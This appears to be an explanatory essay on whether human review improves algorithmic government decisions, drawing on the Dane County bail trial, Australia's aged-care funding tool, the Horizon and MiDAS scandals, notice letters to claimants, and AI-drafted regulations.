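When an audit finds that a model makes mistakes, the agency often replies that an official checks every result and can overrule it. Whether this review helps depends on how many wrong results officials correct and how many correct results they overturn.

Suppose a tool grants or refuses 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Officials review them all, correct 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the correct results:

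```
errors the officials correct       40% of 500     =  200
errors they miss                   500 − 200      =  300
correct results they overturn       3% of 9,500   =  285
errors after review                300 + 285      =  585
```

The review raised the number of errors from 500 to 585, even though the officials kept 97% of the correct results. They overruled the tool 485 times and were wrong in 285 of those cases. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. To break even here, the officials could have overturned at most about 2.1% of the correct results.

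The same officials would reduce errors if the tool were worse. If it got 2,000 claims wrong, they would correct 800 of those errors and add 240 new ones, leaving 1,440. An agency that replaces a poor tool with a better one should therefore test its review again, because officials who reduced the total number of errors with the old tool may increase it with the new one.

These totals treat all errors as equally serious. If the 200 corrections restored benefits to people who needed them and the 285 new errors were small overpayments, the agency might reasonably prefer 585 errors to 500. It should count wrong refusals and wrong grants separately, and decide how much weight to give each before it sees the results.

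### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, and others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that officials can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant information. Green argues that these policies rely on oversight that people have not been shown to be able to provide.

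Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer. People follow its advice when it is wrong and overlook problems it doesn't flag. Studies found that this persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

In several US jurisdictions, judges often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants and detaining them. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green concludes that people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways, and that explaining the algorithm to them doesn't reliably help. This research dates from 2021 or earlier, before today's language models.

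Green also argues that oversight rules shift the blame for a wrong decision from the agency's leaders, who choose the tool and decide how it fits into the work, to the caseworker who signs the decision. The caseworker's signature reassures the public about a tool they might otherwise reject.

Green's example is the Wisconsin case in which a judge cited COMPAS scores when imposing a six-year sentence. The state's supreme court allowed courts to use the scores partly because judges could disregard them. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green argues that there is no reason to use scores if they may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway.

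He proposes that an agency first justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval before using it. The demand is sensible even if he is too pessimistic about reviewers. He himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence is good reason to distrust untested review, but it doesn't show that review always fails.

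### Facts that no data field holds

Defenders of human review reply that officials know things the tool doesn't. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) explains that a risk tool predicts from recorded facts such as age and criminal history, while a judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo. But irrelevant things, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's manner, can also affect the judge's prediction. Human judgement improves on the tool only if the extra information prevents more errors than these distractions cause.

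Pretrial tools have plenty of room for improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six tools had accuracy scores from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if one defendant goes on to reoffend or miss court and another doesn't, the tool rates the first as riskier 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Officials can use this advantage only if they look for the missing facts. In the heating allowance case, an official who only rechecked the recorded income against the limit would repeat the program's mistake, but one who asked for payslips would find it.

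### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the PSA's scores and recommendation.

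Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA and judge both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA advised cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA advised a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
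| PSA and judge both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from about 30% of cases to about 25%. But the judge required cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation, while the PSA recommended it in more than a third.

To find out whether the PSA made the judge more accurate, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes, as an auditor of a fraud score does. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment allows a comparison anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 1,000 defendants:

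```
                                      without PSA    with PSA
signature bond, new crime                 150           140
signature bond, no new crime              600           610
```

Because the groups were random, each should contain about the same number of people who would commit a crime on a signature bond. With the PSA, the judge gave a signature bond to ten fewer of them, so ten more must have received cash bail. The judge also gave a signature bond to ten more people who committed no crime, so ten fewer must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The PSA therefore prevented about 20 mistakes, even though nobody knows the total number of mistakes in either group. This reasoning assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

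In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement from seeing the PSA in the judge's accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Seeing it also did not make the judge's departures from its advice noticeably more accurate.

The PSA never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. They found that it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, whether or not the judge had the PSA. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge if one unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one failure to require it. The researchers tested weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

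The trial therefore supports keeping a judge in charge, but gives little reason to show the judge the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that showing it only in the cases where it helps most, mainly those with high scores on all three risks, would reduce the rate of mistakes about new crimes by just one percentage point.

They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and asked it to choose. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Current models are much stronger, so this result may be out of date. But a stronger model would still lack any facts that only the judge could see.

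These are interim results from one county. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect. It suggested that the PSA might make the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. *Triage Score* (2026) extends the research to a randomised trial in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information available to the judges, including the written grounds for arrest. They can therefore produce a single estimate of how well the PSA would do alone, rather than only a range, provided their model of the judges' decisions leaves out nothing important.

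Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review mainly covers American studies from 2010 to 2025, also conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found high rates of override but little evidence about when overrides make decisions better or worse.

### Officials who use language models

Much less is known about officials who use language models. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. That result is about accurate chatbots, but a reviewer's main job is to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

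That may be harder with a language model than with a risk score, because checking a summary of a 300-page medical file means going back to the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The participants were labelling data, so officials deciding real claims might be more careful, but they also have more to read.

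Asking the model to explain its output may not help. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. For a disability claim, page references would therefore probably be more useful than a fluent paragraph of reasons.

### Aged-care assessors who cannot overrule the tool

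The judges could disregard the PSA, but Australian aged-care assessors can't override the tool that uses the answers they enter to set a person's funding level and priority. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so an auditor with the full rules and answers should be able to reproduce every funding level.

Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that the government wanted consistent results and, against expert advice, removed the power to override the algorithm. There are eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The algorithm combines 11 separate assessments, each with its own error rate. There is no public evidence that its designers tested whether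 the levels predict the care people need.

Requests for review rose sharply after the tool became mandatory in November 2025. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June, the health department had finalised 606 of them. Of these, 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of the two groups combined. The tool's overall error rate could be much lower, because people are more likely to request a review if they think the result is wrong.

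Some of the errors involved facts that an assessor could easily have recognised as urgent. The tool repeatedly failed to prioritise people with motor neurone disease, who can deteriorate rapidly, and in June the government created a separate priority pathway for them. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of 10 to 11 months.

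The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended letting officials replace clinically inappropriate results. The department replied that it had run 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments to improve the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman pointed out that those trials involved earlier versions.

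The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the report doesn't show how much an override would help. The department argued for consistency, and if assessors could change results freely, two people with the same needs might receive different funding because one had a more generous assessor. But an algorithm will also treat people with different needs alike if it ignores an important fact about them.

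By October, the bill to restore the override had passed the Senate but not the lower house. The online petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses the government of blocking it. A Senate committee has since called for the law to be changed immediately, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

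It has also added an escalation process for complex cases. Liao reports that assessors can change what they enter, but the algorithm still determines the funding. An assessor who disagrees with a result therefore has a reason to adjust the answers until the result changes. This might get the person the right care, but it would leave an auditor with a false record of their condition. Letting assessors openly override the result, and recording when they do, would preserve both the original answers and the assessor's reasons.

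### Too few staff to review everything

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop to check AI's work was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without enough resources. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

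Rojas was talking about IT and security, where an agency can limit the systems an agent can reach. Such limits would not protect a claimant from a wrongful refusal. But staff shortages affect benefit decisions too, as they did when HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of the process. Reviewing 10,000 claims for half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for three officials. A single official could spend only about ten minutes on each claim in that year.

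The agency might do better by reviewing fewer claims more thoroughly. Suppose it can identify 1,000 doubtful claims that contain 300 of the tool's 500 errors. Officials who correct 40% of those errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the 700 correct results would fix 120 errors and add 21. Total errors would fall from 500 to 401, and officials would review only a tenth of the claims. The agency should also review a random sample of the other 9,000 claims, as it would with low fraud scores. It would have to treat the claims nobody reviewed as automated decisions and meet any legal duties that apply to them.

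### How to test the reviewers

An agency can measure a reviewer's contribution by recording the official's view before showing the tool's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this method with workers on an online platform, comparing their first choices with their final answers after they saw AI recommendations. Suppose an official decides 1,000 test claims with known answers:

| | Correct decisions |
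|---|---|
| Official before seeing the tool's result | 850 |
| Official after seeing it | 900 |
| Tool alone | 950 |

The official makes better decisions with the tool than without it, but the tool alone does better than the two together. If the agency compared only the first two rows, it would conclude that the combination worked well.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the tool's answer can also improve the review. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on AI. The software should lock the reviewer's first answer in the case log so that nobody can later change it to match the tool's. Deciding first would remove most of the time saved on long medical files, so the agency could ask for it on a random sample of those.

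The agency can also insert known errors into officials' normal work. For example, an auditor could remove a diagnosis from an AI summary and see whether the official notices. If officials catch 40 of 100 such errors, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The test also needs correct results, to measure how often officials wrongly overturn them. If they overturned 30 of 1,000, the true overturn rate could be from about 2% to 4%. In the opening example, review would slightly reduce errors if that rate were 2% and increase them if it were 4%, so the auditor would need more cases.

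Officials should know that some cases contain errors inserted to test their review, but not which cases. The inserted errors should be about as common as errors in real work, because people who expect one in every third file will read more carefully. The agency must remove or correct every test case before it can affect a claimant. These tests cover only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of, so the agency should also have a specialist recheck some ordinary cases.

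The agency should count overrides in each direction. In cases where the Dane County judge saw the PSA, the judge was more lenient than its recommendation 162 times and harsher 70 times. Reporting only the total of 232 overrides would have hidden this difference. If aged-care assessors could override the tool, they might raise funding far more often than they lowered it, because they meet the person they are assessing but not the others in the queue. With a fixed budget, each increase could make someone else wait longer. More than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, according to Head Topics.

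Counting each official's overrides can show who always defers to the tool and who often departs from it. Suppose 20 officials each receive 500 randomly assigned claims and override an average of 5%. Chance alone would usually produce between 15 and 35 overrides per official, so 45 would be worth investigating. The agency should read those files before criticising anyone, because the official may have found more errors by asking for payslips when others did not.

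Setting a target for how often officials override a tool would be a mistake. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 95% of cases. Frequent agreement therefore does not by itself show that a decision is really automated, although Green notes that some guidance treats it as a sign of this. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that officials need to override very often.

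Officials also need enough time. The agency can measure how long careful reviewers take to find known errors and use that to set each official's caseload. It should also log how long each file is open. An official who approves a 300-page file after 40 seconds has not read it, although one who keeps it open for 40 minutes may not have read it either. Approving a result should take about as much effort as changing it, because tired officials will approve if approval takes one click and an override requires a page of reasons.

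If most officials miss the same inserted error, the agency should look first at their workload, their training and how the software presents the case. Disciplining each official would shift the blame in the way Green describes.

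## Notice, appeal and correction of past decisions

The people a decision affects can often spot errors that a reviewing official misses. A woman who is refused a heating allowance knows which shifts she worked, but she can't point out a mistake in the agency's figures unless the agency tells her which ones it used. She and her lawyer also won't know to request the program's records, including any tamper-evident log, unless they know that the agency used a program and that the records exist.

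### What public registers leave out

Australian law requires federal agencies to publish the rules and practices they apply in decisions about the public. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, but none explained clearly how. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

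Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency can be authorised to automate decisions without doing so. OAIC didn't ask them, but it found outside evidence that two more were probably automating decisions. One agency's website said it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight. A separate legal document showed that its online portal calculated fees automatically. OAIC recommends that every authorised agency state whether it automates decisions, so that the public can tell agencies that don't automate from those that don't disclose it.

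Draft guidelines would ask agencies to publish how they use generative AI, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*. Mondaq reports that from 10 December 2026, agencies must disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people. People will not learn from these policies whether a program decided their own case.

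Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. About 86% of the systems were for government staff. The entries often described technical features and expected time savings, but rarely explained how staff were trained or how they should handle doubtful results. One border-agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, yet its entry gives almost no information on how officers review the flags.

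The register also doesn't name Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visa applications, so an applicant who searched for it by name would find nothing. Das and colleagues note that it might appear under another name. The department has said that Chinook contains no AI, which could also explain the omission. The researchers studied only the register's text, so they can't tell whether the training and review it doesn't mention take place.

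The US Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory on 12 March 2026, although the duty to publish one dates from a 2020 executive order. According to *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the SBA believed it had nothing to report for 2021 to 2023 because it had looked only in its central technology office. But it had adopted a machine-learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 it compiled an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

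Registers still help journalists and auditors decide where to look, but someone who has just lost a benefit needs a letter about her own case.

### What a useful notice contains

The letter should give the facts the agency used, the rule or main factors it applied, what would have changed the result, and how to challenge it. Suppose the heating agency counted both the son's wages and a shift that the woman never worked. Its letter could read:

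```
DECISION      Heating allowance refused on 5 March

FACTS USED    Your pay in February
                13 weekday shifts at £100       £1,300
                Saturday shift, 14 February        £90
              Your son's pay in February          £150
              Household income                  £1,540
              Source: payroll data received on 3 March

RULE          The limit is £1,500 a month. The heating regulation
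              counts the pay of everyone over sixteen.

HOW WE        A computer program added up your income. An official
DECIDED       confirmed the result without asking for payslips.

WHAT WOULD    You would qualify if your household income were
CHANGE IT     £40 lower.

IF YOU        Tell us by 5 April, by phone, letter or online. Say
DISAGREE      which fact or rule you think is wrong. If you dispute
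              a shift, we will ask your employer for the rota. You
              can ask for the full record of this decision.
```

She can see at once that the £90 is a mistake, because she didn't work on 14 February. Without it, her household income is £1,450 and she qualifies. A lawyer can also see from the letter that the regulation counts a seventeen-year-old's wages, and can compare the regulation with the statute. If the letter had included only "your income is above the limit", both problems would have been hidden.

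The notice is harder to write when a learned model influenced the decision. A list of the most important factors may not show the claimant what to correct. If her fraud score rose because of "employment history", she needs to know which job the agency recorded and on what dates. The agency can alter one fact at a time and rerun the same model to see what would have changed the result. If an official relied on an AI summary, the agency should enclose it, because the claimant may notice errors such as an operation missing from her medical history.

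Even an agency that keeps its fraud indicators secret can disclose the personal data it used.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A person who receives a good notice may still have to prove the computer was wrong. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, which considered the requirement impractical for modern networks and thought most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by wrong data. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

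The Post Office was then installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls in their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon's figures.

A fault that came to light in 2015 shows how a shortfall could arise. A subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Her accounts showed £24,000 that had never existed. Someone who looked only at the accounts couldn't have distinguished the error from a theft.

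To overcome the presumption, a defendant needed evidence that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon.

The evidence came out in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by 555 claimants. In 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew.

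Defenders of the presumption can argue that the real failure was in disclosure, since the error logs would have been enough to rebut the presumption. The presumption is also practical, because nearly all records now pass through a computer and a trial would take far longer if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and email server worked. But it gave the Post Office little reason to look for faults and left defendants to guess which documents to request.

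In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a compromise in which anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known bugs, its security standards and any audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the record. For a benefits agency, this would mean handing over material it should already be keeping.

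An attempt in the House of Lords to add a reliability test for computer evidence to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 failed. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on replacing the presumption, in criminal cases, that computers work correctly. It suggested that any new rule exclude routine material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. The call closed that April without committing the government to a new rule.

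An agency can change its own procedure without waiting for Parliament. If it holds all the records and says that someone owes money, it should have to prove the debt. Robodebt did the reverse by asking people to disprove an average, sometimes with years-old payslips.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency also left people to disprove a computer's conclusion. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' records with employers' reports and flagged mismatches as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt's formula did with a year's earnings.

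MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people no longer checked because they had gone back to work. MiDAS could issue a fraud finding against anyone who did not answer within ten days, without an official looking at the file. The agency could demand the money back with interest, add a penalty of four times the original amount, and take the total from wages and tax refunds. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

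The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false findings of fraud. An earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases had found a higher error rate, 93%. Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake, without committing fraud. Nearly half of the findings that staff had a part in were also wrong. That error rate is lower, but it doesn't prove that staff halved the errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

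A very small audit would have exposed the problem. An official who reread 20 of the computer's fraud findings in the first month would probably have found that about 17 were wrong.

After claimants sued in federal court, the agency agreed in 2017 to review past cases, and it refunded about $21 million. The refunds didn't compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes after the agency took their money. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for them. The state argued that the time limit for suing ran from the date of its notices, so the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the limit ran from when the agency took a person's property. In 2022 the court ruled that the claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024,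 more than eight years after the period the agency had reviewed.

### Correcting every affected case

Michigan's experience shows why an agency shouldn't wait for appeals before correcting past decisions. Many people never saw the questionnaire, and those who paid to end the matter had no reason to think thousands of others had received the same accusation.

Suppose a court rules that the heating agency may not count the wages of anyone under eighteen. The agency could correct its past decisions as follows, with invented figures:

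1. It stops using the unlawful rule and suspends collection of any debts based on it.
2. It searches its records for every decision that counted a minor's wages, and finds 2,000 among 12,000 refusals. It includes people who appealed and lost.
3. It reruns the 2,000 cases with the corrected rule and the original facts. In 700 of them, household income falls to £1,500 or less.
4. It pays those households what they missed. At £40 a month for an average of 14 months, this comes to £392,000 before interest.
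5. It writes to all 2,000 households, explains the error, and tells the other 1,300 why their result has not changed and how to dispute it.

The agency should at first change only the faulty part of the calculation. If it also used current payroll data, nobody could tell whether a result had changed because of the ruling or because an employer had edited a record. It should add the new decision to the log and keep the old one, so that an auditor can compare the two.

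Records won't identify everyone affected, because a household that read the published rule and never applied has no file. The agency therefore also has to advertise the correction and accept late applications. If it has lost the records of some refusals, it could ask those people for evidence, but it shouldn't reject them because its own records are missing. If some households received too much because of the same error, the agency could reasonably let them keep the money, since they relied on its decision.

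If a learned model made poor judgements, officials would have to decide the affected claims again from the original files rather than rerun them through a new version, which may be wrong in other ways. Correction is also harder when people compete for a fixed number of places. The State Department's second visa draw, for example, took away the apparent wins of people who had done nothing wrong.

Individual appeals were far too slow to correct the Horizon convictions. By the start of 2024, courts had overturned only about 100 of more than 900. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met set criteria, such as the type and date of the offence. Ministers accepted that this would also clear some guilty people. A benefits agency deciding whether to reverse refusals in bulk faces an easier choice, because the worst result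 of reversing too many is usually some unnecessary payments.

### Regulations written with AI

An error in a regulation can affect everyone the regulation covers, but those people don't receive individual explanations of how the agency wrote it. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored an important issue or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. Challengers therefore rely heavily on the public record of how the agency reached its decision.

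The Department of Transportation plans to use a version of Google's Gemini to draft rules on matters such as aircraft safety and gas pipelines. ProPublica reported that a presenter told staff the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing. *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), Salon's reprint of the investigation, reports that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. The department's general counsel told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough."

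Other agencies use AI to choose which rules to repeal. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The housing department received recommendations from SweetREX, a tool that had reviewed more than a thousand sections of its regulations. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* reports that staff had to justify any disagreement with the tool in writing, which made agreeing easier than objecting.

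AI also sorts public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. Former officials warned Lee that courts might overturn rules made with such tools. AI could easily misclassify a comment such as "I support cleaner air, so please withdraw this rule."

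Lawyers disagree about how much of this belongs in the public record. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency should have to explain how it chose and prompted a language model, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable, just as agencies already have to explain the assumptions and methods of mathematical models. Ascher and Lewis also object to a Department of Government Efficiency proposal that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated repeal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or less than 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

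In a comment on a 2025 proposal by the Office of Personnel Management, Ascher's organisation asked for the prompts, the outputs, and an account of how staff had used and checked them. But Ascher concedes in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that current law may not require disclosure of every use. An agency could reply that courts judge the reasons it publishes, and that it has never had to reveal which employee wrote the first draft. That reply is fair when AI only tidies the prose, but much weaker if the model chose the policy or summarised evidence that officials didn't read, because the published reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision.

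Challengers also have to know that AI was involved. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarises law professor Bridget Dooling's argument that agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings and that readers may not detect it. Courts generally presume that officials have done their work properly, which makes it harder to find out who wrote a rule. As with Horizon, the person trying to overcome the presumption doesn't have the records they need as evidence.

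Agencies have mostly answered in general terms. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on "certain rulemakings", according to Chemnick's *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (2025). Environmental groups demanded detailed disclosure of AI use in EPA's plan to repeal the finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, Inside EPA reported in *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). Ascher and Lewis note that EPA maintains comment processing still requires human supervision, but this doesn't tell commenters whether a person read their letters. EPA may be using AI less than its critics fear, since the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that the agency's published inventory fell well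 short of its stated plans.

Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, sued four agencies for records about their use of AI in deregulation, according to FedScoop. Skerry (2026), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. A complete ban would also rule out uses that outsiders can check fairly easily, such as sorting comments. Because most comments are public, an agency could publish the label its tool gave each one, along with the prompt and the model version. Anyone could then read a random sample of 300 and count the mistakes before the agency finalizes the rule.
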